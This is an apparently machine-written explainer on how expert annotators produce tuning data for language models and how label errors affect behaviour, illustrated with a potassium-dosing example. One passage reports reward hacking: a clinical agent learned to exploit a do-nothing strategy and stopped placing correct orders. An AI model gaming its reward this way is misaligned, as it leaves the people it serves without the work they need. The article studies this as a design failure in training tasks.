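# Expert-written data for tuning language models: what it consists of and how its quality affects behaviour

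## What expert annotators produce and how a model learns from it

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers build it in two broad stages. In pre-training, they train the model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing, most of it from the internet. In tuning, they train it further on material that people have written or judged, so that it answers questions, follows instructions and avoids certain harms. The people paid to write or judge this material are called annotators. Some are crowdworkers, who come from general online pools and need no qualification in any subject. Others are experts, such as doctors, lawyers, scientists and programmers, hired for their training or work experience.

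Experts cost more to hire, and developers who hire them assume that better-qualified people produce better data and that better data produces a better-behaved model. Knowing what annotators produce and how training uses it helps explain how either assumption can be wrong.

### Why a pre-trained model needs tuning

A pre-trained model continues text, and the most likely continuation of a request is often not an answer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributed the shortcomings of GPT-3, the company's main language model at the time, to its being trained to predict the next word of internet text rather than to do what a user wants. When OpenAI asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, it produced more requests of the same sort, about gravity, relativity and the big bang. This is a sensible prediction of web text, since such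 a request could easily come from a list of exercises.

OpenAI used less than 2% as much computing and data for tuning as for pre-training, and described tuning as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to draw out. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the research paper behind OpenAI's tuned models, describes work with about 40 contractors. Annotators preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. A few dozen people can therefore greatly change how a model behaves, and their mistakes can have an equally large effect.

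Suppose a junior doctor types this question: "My patient is stable and takes a diuretic. Her potassium is 3.1 mmol per litre. What should I give her?" The medicine is fairly settled. *SEOM guidelines on hydroelectrolytic disorders* classes a level between 3.0 and 3.5 as mild and says 40 to 100 mmol of potassium a day is enough to treat it. *Potassium Homeostasis and the Systemic Consequences of Intracellular Potassium Deficiency* recommends potassium by mouth for stable patients and a drip only for those who have a severe deficiency or cannot take it by mouth. The dose should also depend on kidney function, because too much potassium is dangerous. *Hypokalemia in Diabetes Mellitus Setting* advises correcting any magnesium shortage first, since the shortage can stop potassium from recovering. An annotator can put this knowledge into a model in five ways.

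### A demonstration, and instruction tuning

An expert annotator's simplest task is to write an answer to a question, following some guidelines on length and tone. For example, asked about a patient taking a diuretic whose potassium is low, a doctor might write that the deficiency is mild, that 40 mmol of potassium chloride by mouth is a reasonable start if the kidneys are working normally, and that someone should check the magnesium, correct it if it is low, and review the diuretic. The developer stores the question and answer as a pair, called a demonstration. Training a model on a collection of demonstrations is called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning.

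Training works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The developer shows the model the question and the answer so far, looks up the probability that the model gave to the token the doctor wrote next, and adjusts the parameters to raise it. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) gives the standard loss, the quantity that training pushes down, which in slightly tidied notation is

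$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log P_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\;y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,t-1}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of demonstrations, *x* is a prompt, the subscripted *y* terms are the tokens of the written answer, *T* is the length of that answer, and θ is the model's parameters. If the model has reached "potassium chloride by" and gives the next token, "mouth", a probability of 0.2, that token adds about 1.6 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the token adds only about 0.2.

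The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. If the doctor mistypes 40 as 400, the model learns 400 just as it would have learned 40. The formula also doesn't separate medical content from style, so the model learns the dose, the answer's length, its tone and the habit of mentioning magnesium together.

A model can learn conventions of style from very few examples. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) describes the data used to train a family of Polish models. Trained annotators wrote or adapted about 38,000 of the training examples, scripts converted another 34,000 from existing language datasets, and other language models generated nearly 6,000. Early versions of the Polish models were inconsistent about how to start the line after an e-mail's greeting, which begins with a small letter in Polish but a capital in English. Fewer than 100 well-written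 e-mails were enough to teach the models this rule and several others. By contrast, a passable e-mail in the style of GPT-4 opened with a word-for-word Polish translation of the English wish that the message finds the reader well, which no Pole would naturally write.

Written answers from specialists are expensive, so many medical projects collect only a few. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes projects in which experts curate a small set of examples and a model generates the rest. The experts' habits, good and bad, then carry over into the generated examples.

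### A preference label, and what learns from it

Judging answers is usually quicker than writing them. For a preference label, the annotator sees the potassium question with two answers, typically from models. Answer A recommends potassium by mouth and a magnesium check. Answer B is longer and more polished, and recommends a drip. The doctor picks A. The record contains the question, both answers and her choice, but not her reason, so the model has to learn from many such choices whether she disliked the drip or just the length.

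Annotators can also rank several answers at once. Ouyang and colleagues had their annotators rank four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

The classic use of these pairs has two steps. First, the developer trains a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single score. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from an instruction-tuned model by replacing its final layer, which chooses tokens, with one that outputs a score. Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's. The gap between two scores represents the probability that an annotator would prefer the higher-scoring answer. Equal scores mean an even chance, a gap of one point means about 73%, and a gap of two means about 88%.

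The second step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For each of many new questions, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts at this stage with no human labels, so the model learned from predictions of what annotators would have chosen. Errors in the labels used to train the reward model can distort those predictions, and how much harm they do depends on whether annotators make different mistakes or the same ones.

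The algorithm also subtracts a penalty as the model's answers drift away from those of the instruction-tuned model it started from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a reward model is accurate only on answers like the ones it was trained on. Without the penalty, the language model can drift toward answers whose scores are unreliable, or collapse into giving the same few high-scoring answers.

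Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues proposed, drops the separate reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. For each labelled pair, it raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, measuring both against the frozen copy, and it makes the largest adjustments for pairs the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under the usual assumption about how people choose between two answers, DPO aims at the same optimum as RLHF. In practice it looks much more like instruction tuning. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same comparison, because the preference data trains the language model directly. Annotators do the same work for either method.

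In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected preference labels from physicians on 7,034 medical questions. The questions came from public collections in which ordinary users had already chosen between the answers. Three physicians relabelled each pair of answers, and the majority choice became the recorded label. All three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs. The other 44.8% were decided by a two-to-one vote, but the data doesn't distinguish those labels from the unanimous ones.

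### Step labels and a written critique

A model can reach the right answer for a bad reason. Imagine that it works through the potassium question like this:

1. A level of 3.1 is below 3.5, so the deficit is mild.
2. The patient is stable, so potassium by mouth is suitable.
3. Magnesium has no bearing on potassium, so there is no need to check it.
4. Give 40 mmol by mouth.

The last line is fine, so anyone who checked only the dose would pass the solution. An annotator giving step labels sees the whole solution split into lines and marks each one right or wrong. Here she would mark the third line wrong, and she might explain in a critique that low magnesium can keep the potassium down, so the magnesium should be measured.

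The best-documented collection of step labels comes from mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 model-written solutions. Annotators saw the problem, the steps and the correct final answer, but no model solution, to avoid tying them to one route. They marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for cases such as a technically valid step that was a poor idea. For most of the collection, they stopped at the first negative step, because labels on steps after an error provide little clean information for training a model.

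These labels train a process reward model, which estimates after each step how likely that step is to be right. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the estimates to score a whole solution. Steps at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.16, so one doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score. They used the scores to pick the best of many solutions. They did not use them for reinforcement learning, though the scores can serve as rewards there too. *MedPRMBench* (2026) applies the same format to medicine, with 13,740 chains of reasoning that have a plus or a minus at the end of each step. The model learns only from these marks.

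Medical reasoning is harder to grade step by step than algebra, because a step can be reasonable on the evidence so far and turn out to be mistaken later. *FaithMed* (2026) therefore grades each step against what the model had found by then, checking, for instance, whether the model appraised the evidence it retrieved. It also compares the step with others taken in a similar position.

A developer can use the critique as a demonstration, so that a model learns to write critiques, or use it to correct the answer and train on the corrected version. In either case, the critique adds the doctor's reason, which a plus or minus leaves out.

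### A rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria, often with weights and often written for a single question. The annotator sees the question, and perhaps some sample answers, and writes down what a good answer has to contain. For the potassium question the record might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Recommends potassium by mouth, starting at about 40 mmol | +5 |
| Makes the dose conditional on kidney function | +4 |
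| Advises checking magnesium and correcting it if low | +4 |
| Suggests reviewing the diuretic | +2 |
| Recommends a drip for this stable patient | −6 |

According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a rubric differs from an overall mark in that its criteria are written down and organised, each one stands on its own, and different graders can check it and get the same result. The finest-grained rubrics consist of yes-or-no items. In training, a model judge (a language model that applies the rubric) usually decides which criteria an answer meets, and the resulting score replaces the reward model's score in reinforcement learning.

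Doctors often edit rubrics instead of writing them. Lyu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 draft between 7 and 20 rubric items for each of their 7,034 questions. One physician flagged wrong, vague or missing items, and a second checked the changes. If they disagreed, the set went through another round, but three quarters of the sets passed in the first. The physicians spent 632 hours in total, or a little over five minutes a question. At that speed they were mostly correcting mistakes in the draft. If neither the model nor the physicians thought of a criterion, the rubric would lack it even when both physicians agreed on the set.

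One rubric can cover many questions if its wording is general enough. Lyu and colleagues reduced their rubrics to 119 principles, sorted by factors such as urgency and whether the user is a professional, and then had a model turn the principles into rubrics for nearly 17,000 new questions. *Health-SCORE* (2026) likewise generalises physician-validated rubrics and reuses them as rewards. It is not yet clear whether a model could do all of this work without experts. *ConRub-Med* (2026), which generates its rubrics from agreement among several models, cites benchmark results showing a persistent gap between expert-written and model-written rubrics.

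### A practice task with a checker

The last kind of data is an exercise that a computer can mark. The expert starts with a blank specification and a simulated record system. She writes an instruction, the rule for a correct result and the cases the model will practise on. A programmer then turns the rule into a checker that marks the model's attempts, so nobody has to read them.

*MedAgentBench* (2025) has such a task for potassium, one of 300 that two internal medicine physicians supplied. The model must look up a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is below the threshold, order 10 mEq of replacement potassium for every 0.1 below 3.5. (For potassium, one mEq is one mmol.) Our patient at 3.1 is 0.4 short, so the right order is 40 mEq.

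Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues trained a small model on tasks like this one in *World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (2026). The model tried each case four times. A correct result earned 1 point, and a partly correct order earned a fraction of a point. An order for a patient who needed nothing lost 0.15 points, and finishing without opening the record lost 0.20. The algorithm made the better attempts more likely relative to the worse ones. If all four attempts scored the same, the model learned nothing from that case.

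This saves a great deal of labour, but all the risk then lies in the design of the task. In an earlier version of the collection, so many patients needed no treatment that a program that did nothing passed 41.7% of the cases. A model trained on that version learned to exploit this within 200 training steps and stopped placing correct orders altogether. This would have happened even if every rule the clinicians had written was right, because the fault lay in the mix of cases. Mantravadi and colleagues rebalanced the collection, which reduced the pass rate for doing nothing to 8.9%.

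A model can't learn some knowledge through practice. A few tasks required the exact catalogue number for a drug or an order. An otherwise sound order with the wrong number scored no better than any other wrong guess, so the score didn't help the model find the right number, which a single demonstration can supply.

A checker also marks only what its designer thought to check. The dosing rule above ignores kidney function and magnesium, so a model could follow it perfectly and harm a patient with failing kidneys. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) notes more generally that a checker which scores only the final action can reward a procedure that would fail as soon as the case changed. One remedy is to also check the steps before the final action. In *PhysicianBench*, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) split 100 tasks from real consultations into 670 checkpoints.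 Code verifies the orders, and model judges assess the reasoning and written notes. *PhysicianBench* is a test, but the same design would work for training. This design is part checker and part rubric, and the boundary between the two is not sharp.

### Who counts as an expert

In medicine, "expert" usually means someone with a degree and a licence, and sometimes seniority. The 111 physicians in *ClinAlign* included attending and chief physicians, and the largest groups were from surgery and internal medicine. Liu and colleagues had a panel of 11 physicians review their tasks. Other projects look at work history or set a test. Lightman and colleagues let annotators into the main phase of their mathematics project only if they matched the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time on 30 trial questions. They kept adding test questions during the main phase and removed people whose work got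 worse. For the Polish corpus, expertise meant an educated native speaker's command of written Polish.

Credentials and screening tests are proxies for what a developer wants, which is good annotation. A medical licence shows that a surgeon can treat patients. It is weaker evidence that she knows the current advice on potassium, and weaker still that she can explain what she does by habit or apply a 20-page guideline consistently from day to day. A screening test is a closer proxy because it samples the actual work, but it measures agreement with whoever wrote the answer key.

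Ouyang and colleagues screened the annotators who produced their training data, mostly for how well they handled sensitive material, and these annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same suppliers, hired without screening, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening did not raise agreement, though it may well have improved the labels in other ways.

Physicians judge somewhat differently from the public, but they also often disagree with each other. If three physicians are unanimous on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, any two of them agree about 70% of the time on average. Lyu and colleagues found that the same physicians matched the original users' choices 60 to 64% of the time.

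Clear guidelines may matter as much as skilled annotators. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compared an expert, students, crowdworkers and language models on the task of marking opinions in text. The expert's labels were the best, but annotators also misread the guidelines in systematic ways, which the paper attributes to ambiguity in the guidelines. Experts would be prone to such errors too. The study had only one expert, so it could not measure how far two experts would have agreed.

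### Four meanings of quality

People who praise "high-quality data" may mean any of four things, and a dataset can have one without the others.

Correctness is the plainest. The dose is 40 and the doctor wrote 40.

Consistency means that different annotators, or the same annotator on different days, give an item the same judgement. Researchers measure it as agreement, which is much easier than measuring correctness because it needs no answer key. But high agreement can be mistaken for correctness. Random error lowers agreement, and averaging many labels reduces it. Systematic error, which annotators share, leaves agreement high. For example, if every doctor on a project learned the same outdated rule about magnesium, their labels would agree but be wrong.

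Coverage is the range of cases the data contains. A thousand correct answers about mild potassium loss teach a model little about a patient with kidney failure. The do-nothing trick in the hospital tasks also resulted from poor coverage. Lightman and colleagues had annotators focus on solutions that their current process reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because obvious mistakes taught the model less.

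Fit is the match between the data and the behaviour the developer wants. A correct answer written for a junior doctor can be useless to a patient. The instructions given to annotators can also cause a poor fit. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators labelling training data to put helpfulness first when it conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, but told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Annotators who followed the training guidelines exactly were therefore producing good labels for a somewhat different model from the one the researchers said they wanted.

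### The evidence on quality and behaviour

Five kinds of evidence bear on how much any of this changes a model. Theoretical work derives what must follow if annotation errors have a certain form, which helps researchers decide which errors to worry about. Audits count mistakes and disagreements in finished labels, which shows how common errors are in practice but not how they affect a model. Controlled experiments train copies of one model on datasets that differ in a single respect. They provide the best evidence of cause and effect, though often on models much smaller than the ones people use. Developers' reports cover those larger models, but a company changes many things between versions and has a product to sell. Annotators' accounts can seldom link a particular bad label to a particular bad answer, but they are the best source on what causes bad labels, including unclear guidelines,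 pay and deadlines.

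## What theory predicts when annotations are wrong

We can use simple probability to calculate how much harm mistaken preference labels do when annotators err independently, and how much more they do when annotators make the same mistakes. Demonstrations are harder to analyse, because a model can learn a bad habit even from a correct one.

### Random mistakes in preference labels

Reward models and DPO both usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two answers' scores, *s*, into the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B:

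$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

The gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds, so it can be calculated from a probability. If 90% of competent doctors would choose the answer that recommends potassium by mouth over the one that recommends a drip, the odds are nine to one and the gap is ln 9, or about 2.20.

Suppose annotators record the wrong choice 20% of the time, regardless of the question, because they are tired or misclick. The share of labels favouring the better answer falls to 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.74, which corresponds to a gap of 1.05. The better answer still scores higher, but by about half as much. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, in which each annotator has their own probability of reporting the choice that the scores imply.

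The ranking of answers stays correct as long as the error rate is below half. A developer needs about three times as many labels to be equally sure of the ranking, and extra labels don't restore the gaps between scores that the errors shrank. Those gaps matter in RLHF because training weighs an answer's score against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Halving every gap has the same effect as doubling that penalty, so the model changes less than it should.

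Random mistakes also shrink large gaps more than small ones. Suppose a third answer gives the dose as 400 mmol instead of 40, and 99% of doctors would choose the correct answer over it. The gap between them is 4.60, which puts the overdose 2.40 points below the drip. With 20% of the labels flipped, the gap falls to 1.35, and the overdose is just 0.30 points below the drip. If annotators compare the two bad answers only with the good one, the reward model will score the dangerous answer barely lower than the poor one.

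Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse because they can reverse the reward model's ranking. Suppose 20% of the labels are again wrong, but all the mistakes fall on the quarter of pairs in which the worse answer is longer. Annotators then get 80% of those pairs wrong, the better answer receives only 26% of the labels, and the gap becomes −1.05. The reward model ranks the worse answer higher in these pairs, and collecting more labels only makes the reversal more certain. The overall error rate is the same in both cases, so a developer can't use it to tell which kind of mistake the data contains.

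### What a majority vote removes

Projects often reduce annotation errors by having several people label each item and keeping the majority choice, as *ClinAlign* did with its physicians. Suppose three annotators each err independently 20% of the time. The majority is wrong if all three err (probability 0.2³ = 0.008) or if exactly two do (probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096), for a total of 10.4%. The error rate falls to 5.8% with five annotators and 2.0% with nine.

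Adding annotators doesn't reduce shared errors. If an outdated rule that all the doctors learned gives the wrong answer to 20% of the questions, the majority vote is wrong on that 20%, whether there are three doctors or 900. Most real projects probably have a mixture of shared and independent errors. If each annotator is wrong on 20% of the questions and half of those errors are shared, a majority vote of three is wrong about 13% of the time, and no number of annotators can get it below 10%.

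Majority voting also requires annotators who are right more often than not. If three annotators each err 60% of the time, their majority is wrong 65% of the time, so voting makes the labels worse. This is a good reason to hire experts for difficult questions, because adding more people doesn't make up for a lack of relevant knowledge. But voting can fail with experts too. Some questions are so specialised that only one doctor in three would answer correctly, and the other two would outvote that doctor.

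### Why imitation copies shared mistakes

Instruction tuning pushes a model to match the distribution of answers in its training data. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when several experts supply those answers and data is unlimited, the model reproduces the average of the experts. If 60% of doctors leave out the magnesium check, the model leaves it out 60% of the time. At least one of the experts does as well as the model or better, since an average can't exceed its highest member.

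A model can still outperform the experts it learned from if the developer runs it at a low temperature, a setting that makes it pick its most probable continuation almost every time. Zhang and colleagues showed that this amounts to a majority vote among the experts. They trained small models on online chess games by players rated below a set limit. At a very low temperature, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500. Weak players tend to blunder in different ways, so the majority vote removes many of the blunders. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass those players, which Zhang and colleagues linked to a lack of diversity in its data.

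*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) notes that the vote works only if the experts' errors are uncorrelated. When most of the experts make the same mistake, a low temperature makes it more frequent. The model that omitted the magnesium check in 60% of its answers would, at a low temperature, omit it in nearly all.

Even random slips can make learning much harder when answers are long. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, studied an expert who slips with some fixed probability at every step. At a rate of 1%, only about 13% of 200-step answers contain no slip, so the data contains few examples of the later steps of a fully correct answer. They proved that the number of written examples a learner needs can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. At a 1% slip rate, the factor in their bound is about 8 for 200 steps and about 24,000 for 1,000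 steps. This is compatible with the more encouraging result about chess, because Zhang and colleagues' theory assumes unlimited data.

The exponential growth disappears if the learner writes its own answers and the expert shows, at each step, what they would have done. Sriraman and colleagues tested a method of this kind on school mathematics problems and on a task of adding 31 numbers and finding the remainder after division by seven. With a noisy expert, it clearly beat imitation of fixed examples on both. The experts in these tests were automated, and no doctor could comment on every token a model produces. Still, the result is a reason for experts to spend some of their time correcting the model's own attempts, as with step labels and critiques, instead of writing more examples.

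### Correct demonstrations of facts the model lacks

A well-known argument holds that even an accurate demonstration can do harm. It is associated with John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who lectured on the subject at Berkeley on 19 April 2023. Berkeley News based its article *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful* on that lecture.

The technology news site The Decoder reported that Schulman compared a pre-trained model to a network of stored facts, and tuning to learning how to use them. Suppose an annotator writes that the genre of *Star Wars* is science fiction. The model already has this fact, so the demonstration teaches it to answer correctly from what it has stored. Suppose the annotator also writes that the spin-off film about Han Solo is called *Solo*, and the model has no record of the film. The answer is true, but training on it teaches the model to produce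 a title it has no basis for.

Goldberg (2023) develops the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. If the model lacks the fact an answer depends on, it may simply memorise that question and its answer, which has little effect, good or bad. Or it may generalise, and learn to make up a plausible answer whenever it lacks a fact. Developers want tuning to generalise, so they can't count on the model only memorising. Careful annotators can't prevent the problem either, because they can't see which facts the model has stored.

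If the argument is right, it applies especially to experts. A specialist knows more obscure facts than a crowdworker, so her demonstrations are more likely to contain facts that the model lacks, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong with them.

The same thing can happen with information about a particular case. *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, an essay on an AI safety forum, considers a demonstrator who has seen something the model has not. If our doctor has read the patient's blood results and knows that the kidneys are working normally, she might recommend 40 mmol without asking about them. A model trained to imitate her without access to the results will in effect guess that the kidneys are normal and answer as if it had checked. If the demonstrator knows less than the model, the model learns not to use its extra knowledge.

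Schulman proposes a remedy in which annotators first write some demonstrations that express uncertainty, question a false premise or admit an error, so that the model learns how to do these things. Reinforcement learning then teaches it when to do them, because the model makes its own guesses and loses points for bad ones. Goldberg suggests a high reward for a correct answer, a lower one for "I don't know", and a strong penalty for a wrong answer. With rewards of 1, 0 and −3, for example, answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" only when the model has more than a 75% chance of being right.

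A reward model trained on preference labels is a rough tool for teaching a model when to guess. As Schulman pointed out, it predicts which answer people will prefer but doesn't measure well how much better that answer is. Label noise makes it rougher. Suppose annotators compare correct and wrong answers only with "I don't know", and flip 20% of their labels at random. The penalty for a wrong answer then shrinks more than the reward for a correct one, and the break-even confidence for guessing falls from 75% to about 68%. Careless labelling would therefore make the model somewhat more willing to guess, even if no annotator preferred guessing.

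Goldberg says his argument provably holds, which is too strong. It depends on the model learning a general habit of answering whether or not it knows the answer, and readers of his post questioned this. One suggested that if tuning adjusts all of a model's parameters, it might just add the missing fact. Another pointed out that in the results of Ouyang and colleagues, the instruction-tuned models made things up less often than those trained further with RLHF. A third replied that this was true only of the largest model. Later experiments broadly support Schulman. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learn new facts slowly and make more things up as they learn them. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that adding a few familiar facts late in training reduced the effect.

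### Estimating how reliable each annotator is

A majority vote gives everyone equal weight, which wastes information if some annotators are much better than others. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to find the better annotators without an answer key. Their method starts with a rough guess at the correct answers, such as the majority choices. It then tabulates how often each annotator gave each label for each estimated answer. It uses these tables to estimate the answers again, giving more weight to annotators with better records, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

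On a yes-or-no question, the best weight for an annotator's answer is the logarithm of the odds that the annotator is right. Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, while two people who are each right 60% of the time get about 0.41 each. The more accurate annotator therefore outvotes the other two combined.

*REALM*, a method first released in April 2026, does this while it trains a language model. In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) treat each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

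$$P(\text{annotator } i \text{ chooses } y)=\beta_i\,P_\theta(y\mid Q)+\frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

*Q* is the question, *K* is the number of possible answers, and β is the annotator's reliability, from 0 for pure guessing to 1 for full reliability. Training adjusts the reliabilities along with the model's parameters. If an annotator picks one of four options and the model gives that option a probability of only 5%, the formula gives her choice a probability of 7% when her reliability is 0.9 and 23% when it is 0.1. Her choice is more probable at the lower reliability, so training lowers her reliability, and her later labels then have less influence on the model.

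Ghiasvand and colleagues tested *REALM* on labels from real crowdworkers, who had judged whether comments were personal attacks, whether they were toxic, and whether a text was positive or negative. The models were small, with at most 780 million parameters. Annotator quality varied widely in these three datasets, and *REALM* beat the best alternative in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.9 percentage points. On personal attacks, where about half the workers did barely better than chance, the smaller model reached 93.5% accuracy, against 91.6% with Dawid and Skene's method and 84.9% with majority voting. On toxicity, majority voting did worse than using the raw labels.

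*REALM* gained nothing on a fourth dataset, in which trained raters of similar quality had labelled emotions. An expert annotation project that has already screened its annotators well may also have little variation in quality for the method to use. *REALM* also requires a fixed list of possible answers, so it can't weigh written demonstrations.

In another set of tests, the researchers simulated three annotators answering multiple-choice questions, and *REALM* beat ordinary training in 152 of 162 set-ups. The biggest gain, 50 points, came from an unusual set-up with two-option questions, where two of the three annotators were wrong 90% of the time and so nearly always gave the opposite of the right answer. Ordinary training reproduced their errors and got 26% of the questions right, well below the 50% expected from guessing, while *REALM* got 76%.

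When annotators disagree systematically, the labels alone cannot show which group is right. Hosseini and colleagues explain this difficulty in their work on preference labels. Their method gives each annotator a trust value, which is positive for a reliable annotator, near zero for a random one, and negative for one who consistently prefers the worse option. The method reverses the choices of annotators with negative values. But if every score and every trust value changes sign together, the predicted labels stay the same.

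In practice, their method favours whichever group of annotators is larger. In simulations with three reliable annotators and one who reversed every preference, it found the correct ranking in all 200 runs. With one reliable annotator and three reversed ones, it failed in all 200. *REALM* probably avoided this failure because the language model's existing knowledge of the questions was enough to favour the truthful minority. A developer can't rely on that in subjects where the model is weak, which are the ones that most need experts.

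Systematic error in a group of experts poses the same problem. If nine doctors follow an outdated rule and one follows the current one, an algorithm of this kind will rate the tenth as unreliable. To detect the error, the developer needs evidence other than the labels, such as a verified answer key or data on patient outcomes.

### When disagreement is not an error

All of these methods assume that a correct label exists. In the philosophical paper *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (April 2026) argues that whether there is a correct label depends on why the developer asks annotators for labels. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority to decide, on behalf of a wider public, how the model should behave, rather as a small legislature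 would.

| Role of the annotators | Whom to hire | What counts as an error | What to do with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who choose as the designers would | A label the designers would reject | Treat it as noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People with knowledge of the subject | A label that is false | Usually take the majority |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of those views | A misreport of what the community thinks | Keep the percentages |
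| Authority of a public | A random or representative sample | Only a label that no reasonable reading of the question allows | Settle it by a fair rule, such as a vote |

Coyne gives the correctness of a medication dose as an example of a fact, so the designers should defer to doctors on our potassium question. Whether the model sounds excited or neutral is mostly for the designers to decide, and medical expertise is irrelevant to it. Coyne thinks a representative public should decide whether the model takes a position in a political controversy. A panel of experts would be the wrong group to ask, even if its members agreed closely.

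Existing projects differ in which role they assume. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning their models to their own preferences as researchers, and they screened annotators partly by agreement with their own rankings, which fits extension. For a 2022 paper on RLHF, Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter them by agreement, which Coyne classes as evidence. His example of authority is "jury learning", a 2022 proposal in which the developer openly chooses whose judgements decide the outcome, and in what proportions.

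Mixing the roles causes problems. A developer who wants to know a community's standards but dismisses annotators for disagreeing with the designers will end up with the designers' standards. Vague instructions cause a similar problem. If annotators are told only to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", one may apply what she takes to be company policy, another her own conscience, and a third the views of people around her. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why agreement between annotators is often low. More careful annotators wouldn't fix this, because the annotators are already giving correct answers to different questions.

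The distinction also affects how to read *REALM*'s results. Ghiasvand and colleagues designed the algorithm for tasks with a single correct answer, yet two of their real datasets concern personal attacks and toxic comments. The algorithm reduces the influence of annotators with low reliability scores. If toxicity depends on a community's standards, as Coyne says of offensiveness, such an annotator may be careless or may belong to a minority that reads the comments differently.

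In this section's first example, where 74% of labels favour one answer, the true preference may be 90%, lowered by random labelling mistakes, or the public may really be divided 74 to 26. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a gap of 1.05 in both cases. The developer should correct for the noise and widen the gap in the first case, but doing so in the second would misrepresent what people want.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation by the type of question, with different people, instructions and checks for each. For the potassium answer, doctors would judge the dose and staff chosen by the designers would judge the tone. This costs more than asking one annotator which answer is better, and the developer must still decide how much each judgement should count when the safest answer is also the least readable.

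## Audits of expert judgements: errors and disagreement

In an audit, either several people judge the same items or a specialist rechecks finished ones.

### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items that two annotators label the same way. It can be high even when they rarely flag the same items. Suppose two doctors each read the same 100 answers and flag ten as unsafe, but have only one flagged answer in common. They still agree on 82 answers, because both flagged one and neither flagged 81. Two people who each flagged ten answers at random would also agree on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

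Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so our two doctors score 0.

Because kappa corrects for chance agreement, a higher percentage agreement can go with a lower kappa. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of OpenAI's medical test HealthBench, two physicians judged whether answers met 911 criteria. They agreed on 75.6% and would have agreed on about 50% by chance, so kappa was 0.51. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), three language models sorted HealthBench's criteria by type. They agreed 80% of the time, but one type was so common that they would have agreed 65% of the time by chance, so kappa was only 0.43. Chance agreement on preference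 labels is usually near 50%, so the 70% agreement between physicians in *ClinAlign* corresponds to a kappa of about 0.4.

HealthBench uses a measure called macro-F1, as does *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test. This measure treats one doctor's labels as the answer key, scores the other's separately for "met" and "not met", and averages the two scores. Our two doctors would get 0.9 for safe answers and 0.1 for unsafe ones, an average of 0.5.

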